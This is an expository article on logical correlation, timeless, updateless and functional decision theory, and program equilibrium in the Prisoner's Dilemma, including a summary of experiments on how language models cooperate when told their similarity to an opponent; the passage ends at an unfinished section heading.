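# Logical correlation and the choice to compute less: timeless decision theory and program equilibrium

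## The games, the decision theories and logical correlation

Logical correlation is a dependence between the outputs of two decision procedures where neither output causes the other. In the simplest case, the procedures are two copies of one program, so learning what one copy will do also tells you what the other will do. Decision theorists care about logical correlation because it seems to give selfish agents a reason to cooperate in games where, on the usual analysis, they have none.

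It also leads to a puzzle, which is that an agent that can compute more may earn less. Suppose two agents cooperate, each because its own choice is a good guide to the other's. If one of them gets a far faster computer, it can work out the other's move before choosing its own. Its own choice then gives it no further information about the other's, so it loses its reason to cooperate. If the slower agent foresees this, it won't cooperate either, and the faster agent does worse than it did with the old computer. This raises the question of whether an agent can choose to compute less.

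Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that rational agents should not regret having more computing power "because they can always use less". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on the same forum, replied that they can't always, because the decision to compute less may be correlated with the opponent's decision to do the same, and an opponent too weak to simulate the agent may not trust it. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had yet shown to his satisfaction that weaker agents win. Extra power also doesn't hurt in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the opponent wins. Whether extra power hurts depends largely on which game the agents play and how they decide.

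### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect, without talking to each other. Each cares only about their own payoff. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

You do better by defecting whatever the other player does, because you get 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1, though both could have had 3 by cooperating.

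Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, has one player and a predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already left, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would one-box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), similar predictions have been right 99% of the time.

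There is a good argument for each choice. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking one gets you $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 and taking one gets you nothing. Taking both is better by $1,000 either way, and nothing you do now can change what the box contains. But most people who take one box get $1,000,000, while most who take both get $1,000.

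### Five ways of choosing

As Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, tells the history, the quarrel over Newcomb's problem split decision theory into two camps.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put the difference in two formulas. Let *a* be an act, *s* a possible state of the world, P the agent's probabilities, and u the value it puts on the outcome o[*a*, *s*]. Then

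EDT: U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · u(o[*a*, *s*])

CDT: U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(*a*)) · u(o[*a*, *s*])

where the sum runs over all the states. The expression P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given the news that the agent performs *a*. The expression P(*s* | do(*a*)) is its probability after an imagined intervention that sets the act to *a* and leaves alone everything the act does not cause.

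In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent's choice is strong evidence about whether the box is full. Given that it takes one box, the chance of the million is 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Given that it takes both, the chance is 0.01, so two-boxing is worth $10,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000. A CDT agent starts from some probability *q* that the box is full and uses the same *q* for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both boxes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a CDT agent that assigns probability *q* to the other player cooperating expects 3*q* from cooperation and 4*q* + 1 from defection, so it defects whatever the value of *q*.

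Yudkowsky outlined timeless decision theory (TDT) in the 2009 post and presented it at length in the 2010 paper. A TDT agent chooses as though it were setting the output of the abstract computation it implements, wherever that computation runs. It calculates much as a CDT agent does, but imagines intervening on the result of the computation instead of on the physical act. If Newcomb's predictor made its forecast by working through a model of the agent, then the agent's computation also ran inside the predictor. When the agent imagines that computation returning "one box", it also imagines the predictor forecasting "one box" and filling the opaque box. The TDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box and leaves the $1,000.

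Also in August, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed what people later called updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent knows its own source code and has a string of data containing everything it remembers and perceives. It asks what would follow, in all the possible worlds it cares about, if its code returned each possible output for this data. It does not first update on the data by ruling worlds out, so it chooses the output that looks best from a standpoint prior to its observations.

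Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. When the coin comes up heads, an agent that updates on the result sees only a loss of $100 and keeps its money. A UDT agent still counts both outcomes. A policy of paying loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 the other half, an average gain of $4,950 if the prediction is accurate, so the UDT agent pays.

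Dai soon found a fault in his first version, which picked an output only for the input the agent had received. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each copy $10 if they choose different options from A and B without communicating. If copy 1 supposes that copy 2 will choose as it does, nothing it does will earn the money. If it supposes that copy 2 will choose the opposite, A and B look equally good, and it might as well take A. Copy 2 reasons identically and also takes A, so neither is paid. The agent can avoid this by choosing a whole rule before looking at its number ("A if I am 1, B if I am 2") and then applying the rule to that number. A rule that specifies what to do for each thing the agent might observe or compute is called a policy, and UDT has come to mean choosing a policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both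 versions formally as UDT1 and UDT1.1.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the later published form of the TDT idea. Soares and Levinstein introduced it in 2017, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave it a longer treatment that year. The *Journal of Philosophy* published a version by Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in 2020. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function yields the best result. Soares and Levinstein describe the theory as a generalisation of Dai's UDT and a successor to TDT. They also admit that it has a large gap, since a full statement would need to explain what would be the case if a mathematical function returned a different output, and when two algorithms are similar enough to count. The whole approach is in dispute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects, among other things, that an FDT agent's hypotheses are not just about its present choice.

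### What nobody has computed yet

Nobody has computed the decimal digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰. The definition of pi determines that digit, but anyone betting on it today could do no better than give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that mathematics or a program's code already determines but that the agent in question has not computed. Removing this uncertainty requires more computation rather than more observation of the world.

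Ordinary probability theory can't represent logical uncertainty, because it assigns every mathematical truth a probability of one from the start. In his 2009 post, Dai called handling this uncertainty an open problem, and avoided it by assuming that the agent has some subroutine for forming mathematical hunches.

A player's move can be uncertain in this way. One participant in the 2009 discussion imagined a rock-paper-scissors player who picks a move by taking a very long run of the digits of pi, dividing it by 3 and using the remainder. Reading this strategy in full helps the opponent only if they can do the calculation.

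### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's 2009 post describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. You know exactly how each was built and what state it is in, but you have not done the multiplication. When someone tells you that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you conclude that the one on Venus does too, before any signal could have passed between them.

This is odd under the standard theory of causal graphs, which represent causes as arrows between variables. On that theory, if you know everything about the causes of two events and have seen none of their joint effects, any remaining uncertainty about one event should be independent of your uncertainty about the other. Here you knew everything about the causes, yet you could infer what was on the Venusian display from the Martian one. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph lacks a variable for the unknown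 result of the abstract calculation, on which both displays depend. He added that this variable behaves much like an ordinary cause when the machines are fallible. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, we would infer that the third had made an error.

Logical correlation is the dependence between the two displays for someone who is logically uncertain about both. If you had already worked out 123 × 456 and trusted both machines, you would have learned nothing about the display on Venus from the one on Mars. An agent with enough computing power can therefore lose a correlation it was relying on by working out the answer itself.

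Many correlations are not of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the calculators with an old problem, the smoking lesion. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is therefore evidence of having the lesion, so a simple EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent smokes. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion does not compute anything about the agent's decision and would be there whatever the agent's decision function returned. Newcomb's predictor does contain a representation of the decision function, so an FDT agent treats the prediction as it would treat the second calculator.

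Dai named two ways in which agents might come to be logically correlated: shared source code and mutual prediction. Two agents running the same program on the same input must return the same output. People made a similar argument about human reasoners long before anyone applied it to programs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote a later statement of it by J. V. Howard, who compared two rational players to two good students given the same sum. In mutual prediction, the programs may differ, but each agent has a model of the other and acts on it. Dai wrote at the time that he did not really see how this could work. One difficulty is that if each agent predicts the other by running it, each has to run a copy of itself inside the copy of the other, and so on without end.

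### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists had meanwhile reached a similar idea by studying program games. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then makes its player's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. It is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of program.

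Here is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

```
# cooperate with copies
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

It has to compare the other program with its own text, which is possible because a program can be written to reproduce its own source code, a trick known as quining. Suppose both players submit it. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If you submit anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects. You then get 1 if your program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so you have no reason to change, and neither does the other player. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with no outside enforcer.

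Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both players submit a program that always defects, each gets 1 and neither can gain by switching programs. Exchanging source code adds a better equilibrium but does not remove this one.

Several people found this program independently: Preston McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, whose paper introduced the term "program equilibrium". Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot and point out that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It also needs very little computing power, since it compares two strings of characters and predicts nothing.

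Its weakness is that any difference in the text counts as a mismatch, even one that doesn't change what the program does. Suppose the other player copies the program but changes the comment on the first line to "cooperate with clones". A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so the instructions are still the same, but the texts differ. Your program finds a mismatch and defects, the other program does the same, and both players get 1 instead of 3. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives similar cases in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from 2026. An extra space is enough to cause a mismatch, and so is writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" in place of "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect".

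Players who can talk beforehand may agree on an exact text. Players who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for more complicated games than this one, will hardly ever write the same one. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to be "akin to an all-out war between incompatible cliques". One could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but somebody would have to decide in advance which texts belong on it, because the program does none of that reasoning itself.

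Looser tests of a program's text can be exploited. On AXRP, Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words as a sign that it would cooperate. As he remembered it, the winning entry contained those words and defected anyway.

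## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against a program that differs by one space. A player who reasons from logical correlation doesn't need an exact match. If the other player thinks much as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs, so you might cooperate even though neither of you can see the other's code. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, but it is easy to calculate how strong the correlation would have to be to favor cooperation.

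### How much correlation it takes

Let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates given that you cooperate, and let *b* be the probability that they cooperate given that you don't. In the game from the previous section, cooperating gets you 3 if the other player cooperates and nothing if they defect, so you expect 3*a*. Defecting gets you 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so you expect 5*b* + (1 − *b*), which is 4*b* + 1. An EDT agent therefore cooperates when

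3*a* − 4*b* > 1

If your choice is no evidence about the other player's, *a* and *b* are equal and the left side is −*a*, which is never greater than 1, so an EDT agent defects, as a CDT agent does. Against an exact copy, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the left side is 3 and the EDT agent cooperates. Now suppose the other player makes the same move as you with probability *q*, whichever move you make. Then *a* = *q* and *b* = 1 − *q*, and the condition becomes 7*q* − 4 > 1, so the EDT agent cooperates when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

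Other payoffs give very different thresholds. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can then cancel the payment she authorised and send $1,000 to herself instead. An EDT agent in Alice's place leaves the payment alone if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.001. In the game with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the gap must be more than a third, and larger still if *b* is above zero.

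David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player. His condition for cooperating uses the average of the chance that the other player matches you if you cooperate and the chance that they match you if you defect. With Neal's payoffs, an EDT agent cooperates if that average is above 0.5005. The average is enough there because defecting gains Alice $1,000 whatever Sue does. In our game, defecting gains you 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so you also need to know the two chances separately. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.45, the average is 0.725, which is above 5/7. But 3*a* − 4*b* is 0.9, which is below 1, so an EDT agent defects.

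### Exact copies

Everyone in this dispute accepts that two exact copies of a deterministic program, given the same input, will make the same move. A CDT agent defects against its copy anyway, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. If it starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the copy cooperates, it values cooperating at 0.3 and defecting at 1.4.

The best argument for defecting involves an imaginary adviser who wants you to get as much as possible and can already see the copy's move. The adviser will tell you to defect either way, because defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the copy has cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if it has defected. You know what the advice will be before you hear it, so it seems you should follow it.

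An EDT agent compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The best argument for this is that the agent should expect these payoffs. The CDT agent valued cooperating at 0.3, yet it knows that it will get 3 if it cooperates. It got 0.3 by giving 90% weight to an outcome in which it cooperates and its copy defects, which can't happen. A defender of CDT can reply that 0.3 measures what the act would bring about, given what the agent believed about the copy before choosing, and was never meant as a forecast.

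An FDT agent also cooperates, but it reasons from what its decision function returns rather than treating its choice as evidence about the other copy. Both copies run that function, so if it returned "cooperate", both would cooperate and the agent would get 3, whereas if it returned "defect", both would defect and the agent would get 1.

### Copies that are not quite exact

Most pairs of similar agents differ in some way. The copying may have gone slightly wrong, or the two may have different information. For instance, you might learn that your copy has already moved, though it had no such news about you when it chose. Some people who learn this decide that they can't affect the other's choice and defect, so the news could weaken the correlation. An EDT agent accounts for these differences by adjusting *a* and *b*.

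An EDT agent also has to allow for what it knows about itself. Suppose you notice, while deliberating, that you feel inclined to defect. If you and the near-copy are alike only because something gives you both the same inclinations, you have already learned what you can about theirs by noticing yours. Your final choice gives you no further evidence, so *a* and *b* become equal and an EDT agent defects. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that the players may share the whole process of deliberation, not just a starting inclination. You only find out where that process ends by finishing it, so until then either choice would be evidence about the other player.

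Neal agrees that EDT and CDT conflict here, but he thinks defecting is rational. In his view, Alice learns from her own choice only about the population she and Sue both belong to. If members of one population meet at random, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of partners, and the cooperators end up $1,000 worse off on average. Cooperators could do better if there were several populations, some more cooperative than others, and people met only members of their own population, but Alice can't control which population she comes from.

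This argument is most persuasive when the two players have little in common. With exact copies, each "population" is just the pair, so every cooperator meets a cooperator and gets 3, while every defector meets a defector and gets 1. Neal can still say that you don't control which kind of pair you belong to, but the two sides already disagreed about that.

Belonging to the same population is also limited evidence of what the other player will do. Suppose Alice has no idea what share of people like her cooperate, and treats every share from none to all as equally likely. Her estimate of the probability that Sue will cooperate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if Alice cooperates, and falls to 1/3 if she defects. With Neal's payoffs, an EDT agent would cooperate even if the difference were far smaller. He calculates that, under EDT, Alice should keep cooperating until she knows as much as she would from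 watching about 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated. With our payoffs, though, 3*a* − 4*b* is only 2/3, so an EDT agent defects even when it knows nothing else about the population. It would cooperate only if the other player were closer to a copy.

It is less clear what an FDT agent does. If the other program differs from yours only in a comment, both compute the same function and the agent cooperates. But suppose the other program is a copy of you, changed to stop deliberating a minute earlier, and it agrees with you nine times out of ten. You could treat it as running your function with occasional errors, like a faulty calculator. Then *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, and an FDT agent cooperates. You could also treat it as running a second function, whose output stays the same when you suppose a different output for yours. In that case the agent defects. FDT has no agreed rule for choosing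 between these models, while an EDT agent that accepts the same frequencies cooperates either way.

Differences in values may matter more for correlation than differences in code. Some writers argue that an agent should compromise with the values of everyone who makes decisions in a similar way, even agents too far away to affect, which they call evidential cooperation in large worlds. DiGiovanni (2025) is sceptical. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, he sketches a model in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, correlation is weakest between agents with different values, where compromise would be most useful.

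### Supposing something mathematically impossible

If an FDT agent's decision function returns "defect", that is a mathematical truth, and the agent has to suppose it is false in order to evaluate cooperating. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition.

In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician supposes something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accepts whatever follows, even a contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT worked this way, an agent whose function actually returns "defect" could suppose that it returns "cooperate" and derive both that its copy cooperates and that its copy defects, so the supposition would not help it choose.

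An agent could refuse to draw these conclusions, but it would then have to stay certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Its probabilities would break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. Schwarz points out that this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities when it derives causal decision theory from conditions on an agent's preferences.

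Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output for this problem would change the decision function's outputs for other problems. If it would, the agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of another act in another problem.

The supposition also covers every other agent that follows FDT, and Schwarz thinks this leads to strange advice. He imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. The man has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would have a significant chance of not existing, and he values existing. So FDT recommends that he have children, even though he will be miserable.

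Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is the main open question for their theory. A partial reply is that an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know which of the suppositions is false. Someone who hasn't multiplied 123 by 456 can likewise ask what the calculator on Venus will show if the one on Mars shows 56,088, or if it shows 56,086. Anyone who is logically uncertain already breaks the ordinary rules of probability, so that problem isn't specific to FDT. This reply considerably weakens the first two worries, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities. It also makes FDT look more like EDT, since the agent is now asking what each possible output would be evidence for.

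Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose something possible, namely that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given option in this problem. If the agent also holds fixed that the other player is its exact copy, this supposition still seems to favour cooperation.

But he doesn't think selfish twins should cooperate. He calls FDT's advice to do so "insane", though he admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. If we want agents that cooperate, he would rather change what they care about. If each player values the other's payoff as much as their own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each of them, mutual defection 2, and one player cooperating alone 5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so CDT agents cooperate too. This works for designers who can choose their agents' values, but it doesn't settle what two selfish copies should do.

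### Two causal analyses from 2026

Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticizes authors for saying that one theory "outperforms" another without defining performance. He writes Newcomb's problem as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. One variable is the agent's decision theory, which can influence the prediction, for example through eye movements or brain activity that the predictor measures. The act comes after the prediction, so it can't influence it.

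Sjölander then imagines a policymaker who could give everyone the same decision theory, and asks which theory's agents would earn the most on average. He assumes the agents' beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box. CDT agents take both. Let *x* be the small sum, *z* the large one, and Δ the amount by which teaching people CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. CDT agents earn more if Δ is below *x*/*z*. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, that ratio is 0.001, so EDT agents earn more if teaching CDT raises that chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor looks only at things like age and sex, the theory has no effect on the prediction and CDT agents earn more.

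A supporter of CDT can accept all of this, since teaching someone a theory helps cause the prediction. The result is about which theory to teach and leaves open what to do once the boxes are full. Sjölander leaves games between agents to later work, but his test is easy to apply to exact copies. If you choose a selfish agent's theory before copying the agent, each copy earns 3 with EDT and 1 with CDT. Changing one copy's theory afterwards affects only that copy's move, so making it cooperate lowers its payoff.

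Neal also analyses Newcomb's problem causally, but he starts by asking how the predictor could work. A predictor that relies on statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and Neal argues that people facing it should take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate a participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, participants can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. Taking only the opaque box might then cause the predictor to fill it, so CDT recommends doing so.

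The argument works only if the simulated participant cares about the money the real one gets, so it doesn't carry over to selfish copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A CDT agent may be unsure which of the two copies it is, but defecting causes it to get a higher payoff in either case.

### Where correlation gives no answer

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching moves can be good for both players. Dai's problem of the two numbered copies, who each get $10 if they choose different options, is harder. If the other copy matches you with probability *q*, options A and B are each worth $10 × (1 − *q*) to you. The correlation affects how likely you are to get the money but gives you no reason to prefer either option.

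Choosing a policy, as Dai proposed, solves this for exact copies. The policies "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" and "B if I am 1, A if I am 2" both earn $10 if both copies follow the same one. The two policies are equally good, but exact copies that haven't yet looked at their numbers will break the tie in the same way. Near-copies might break it differently because of a small difference between them, even if they agree completely about which policies are good. If copy 1 picks the first policy and copy 2 picks the second, both choose A and neither gets anything.

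Two agents can also disagree about how correlated they are with a third. Suppose they are on the same side and have to decide together whether to cooperate with it. Both think there is a 90% chance that the third agent cooperates if they do. One thinks the chance is 30% if they defect, which makes 3*a* − 4*b* equal to 1.5 and favours cooperating. The other thinks it is 50%, which gives 0.7 and favours defecting. If they cooperate and the third agent does too, this doesn't settle their disagreement, because they disagreed only about what it would have done if they had defected, which they will never observe.

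It would be better for the agents to compare the methods that produced their numbers than to average the numbers. Each agent estimates *a* and *b* with a set of rules of thumb for guessing the results of computations it hasn't run. The agents can try these rules on many other computations, check the answers, and trust the rules that do best. Or they can pool all their rules from the start and test them against each other on the same questions, which takes more computation but shows how well the rules work together.

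Either way, they have to assume that a rule that does well on questions with known answers will also do well on this one. They also have to be careful not to compute too much, because if they work out what the third agent will do, their own choice stops being evidence about it.

### Giving players a similarity score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies players who receive a single number for how different they are. Each player submits a policy, the two policies together determine the number, and each policy then turns that number into a move (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*).

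Suppose both players submit "cooperate if the difference is small, otherwise defect". Their policies are identical, so both cooperate and get 3. A player who switches to "always defect" raises the difference, so the other player's policy defects and the switcher gets only 1. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as long as every policy that would defect here gets a high enough difference score. The submitted policy is like CliqueBot, but it tolerates harmless differences. CDT agents can also cooperate this way, because the policy each one submits causally affects the score.

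Kundu and colleagues study a simpler case, in which the similarity *s* is fixed in advance. A player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability *s* and will otherwise keep their current strategy. This gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium when *s* is 0, while at *s* = 1 the players must choose whatever is best for both.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defecting expects *s* + 3(1 − *s*), or 3 − 2*s*, where *s* is the chance that the other player switches too. That is more than 2 when *s* is below 50%, and above 50% full cooperation is the only equilibrium. This *s* differs from the *q* in the 5/7 threshold because a player who doesn't follow your change keeps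 their original move. If *s* were instead the chance that the other player makes the same move as you, the threshold in this game would be 75%.

Kundu and colleagues then tested how language models respond to such a score. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. Similarity here meant how alike the two agents were in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also said that both agents were independently maximising their own points and that the other agent could see the same information. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and took ten samples for each decision.

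When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma were:

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at a 70% cooperation rate at 80% similarity, then falls to zero |
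| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every level, with a slow rise |

The models' written reasoning often resembled the arguments in this section. GPT-5.4 mini treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker and defected because defecting was better against either move, even at 100% similarity. Other models used the similarity score as the probability that the other agent would make the same move, and calculated an expected payoff. For the remaining probability, most of these assumed that the other agent would defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. The models rarely appealed to everyone's total payoff, so they seem to have cooperated mostly to earn more points themselves.

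Some of the behaviour followed the formal model closely. Raising the benefit of having a cooperative partner by 3 points lowered the predicted threshold to about 20%, and raising it by 7 points lowered it to about 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. The prompt's wording also mattered. When it described the agents as a certain percentage "different" instead of similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude always defected.

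The researchers also ran four other games with five of the models. In a three-player public goods game, where each player can pay into a shared pot, only Gemini cooperated at high rates. Responses were more mixed in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two sellers can undercut each other's prices. A low similarity score made models less willing to take a risk in the Stag Hunt, where hunting the bigger prize succeeds only if both players try for it. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. Most models swerved, but at 0% similarity Gemma always went straight. Going straight is safe for a driver who is certain to do the opposite of the other, so being different helps here, as it does in Dai's problem.

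These experiments measure behaviour and don't test which decision theory is right. Cooperation at 80% similarity shows that a model accepts a certain kind of argument or responds to a certain kind of prompt. Kundu and colleagues say they can't settle whether an ideally rational agent should reason this way, since a CDT agent would reject the reasoning at any similarity score. They chose the models partly to keep costs down, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones.

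The models did not reliably account for where the scores came from. The researchers told them that the score was based on one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and, as controls, coin tosses and die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that similar coin tosses don't help predict how another agent will play. When the random score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

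Similarity scores based on the models' real answers had mixed effects. In one version, the researchers calculated how often two models agreed on a test and told both the result before they played. With scores from the moral dilemmas, the average payoff was 1.73, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often disagreed, it was 1.02. When the models instead read each other's answers and explanations for that exam and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

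## A Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player can simulate the other

In August 2009, in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a faster computer ends cooperation. The two players reason in similar ways but are not exact copies. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

Most selfish agents would not cooperate in this game, even if they had equally powerful computers. The second player still does better by defecting, whatever the first has done. A first player who expects this also defects, and both get a payoff of 1.

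An EDT agent that moves second does no better. Once it has seen the first player's move, its choice provides no further evidence about that move, so *a* and *b* from the previous section are equal and the agent defects.

### A second player that doesn't update

The second player has four possible policies. Suppose the first player correctly predicts which one it will follow and makes the best move against it:

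| Second player's policy | First player's best move | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 5 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the first player | Defect | 5 | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the first player | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

Copying the first player's move is the best policy, but it requires the second player to accept a payoff of 3 when the first player has already cooperated and defecting would yield 5. A UDT agent can do this because it does not update on the move it sees. It considers what would follow if its code responded to cooperation by cooperating, and it still takes into account the worlds in which the first player defects.

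Let *a* now be the probability that the first player cooperates if the second player's code responds to cooperation by cooperating, and *b* the probability if it responds by defecting. In both cases the second player responds to defection by defecting. Copying is worth 3*a* + (1 − *a*), or 2*a* + 1, and always defecting is worth 5*b* + (1 − *b*), or 4*b* + 1. Copying is better when *a* is more than twice *b*. If the first player is good at predicting its near-copy, *a* might be 0.9 and *b* 0.1, which makes copying worth 2.8 and defecting 1.4.

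The second player's response comes too late to cause the first player's move. The gap between *a* and *b* exists because the first player reasons like the second player or has a model of it. A UDT agent still uses that gap after it has seen the move.

### What the simulation changes

Suppose the second player now has a much faster computer and the first player's source code. It runs the first player's program and finds that the program cooperates. It has worked this out as a mathematical fact rather than learning it by watching. The second player takes this result as given whichever response it considers, so *a* and *b* are both 1. Defecting is worth 5 and copying is worth 3, so the second player defects.

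Dai summarized this as "no uncertainty implies no correlation". The first player foresees the defection and defects too, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. The result would be the same if the players moved at the same time, because the simulation would still make *a* equal to *b*, and the condition for cooperating could never hold.

### What UDT leaves out

The gap in UDT is visible in the formula that Dai had given in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Let Y be a possible output of the agent's code, E a complete history of how the programs it cares about run, and U(E) the value it puts on that history. The agent chooses the Y that maximises

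Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

where P_Y(E) is the probability of history E on the supposition that the code returns Y. These probabilities come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", the source of the hunches that Dai's theory took for granted.

The agent compares only outputs. It doesn't choose how long the subroutine runs or whether the subroutine stops short of a full simulation. A subroutine designed to be as accurate as possible will simulate the first player whenever it can, and will then give the first player's move the same probability for every Y. Dai saw that the second player might do better with a subroutine designed to be less accurate. But his formula offered no way to choose one, and he added the case to his "pile of unsolved problems".

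This form of UDT is updateless about observations but not about its own calculations. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees the coin land heads still gives weight to the world in which it landed tails. But once the agent has calculated that the first player cooperates, it gives no weight to histories in which that player defects, because it now regards them as mathematically impossible.

Choosing a whole policy, as in Dai's later version of UDT, doesn't solve this by itself. The agent would evaluate all four policies in the table with the same subroutine, and the first player's move would be the same under each. Later proposals have the agent choose its policy before it has finished calculating.

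### Whether the faster player has to simulate

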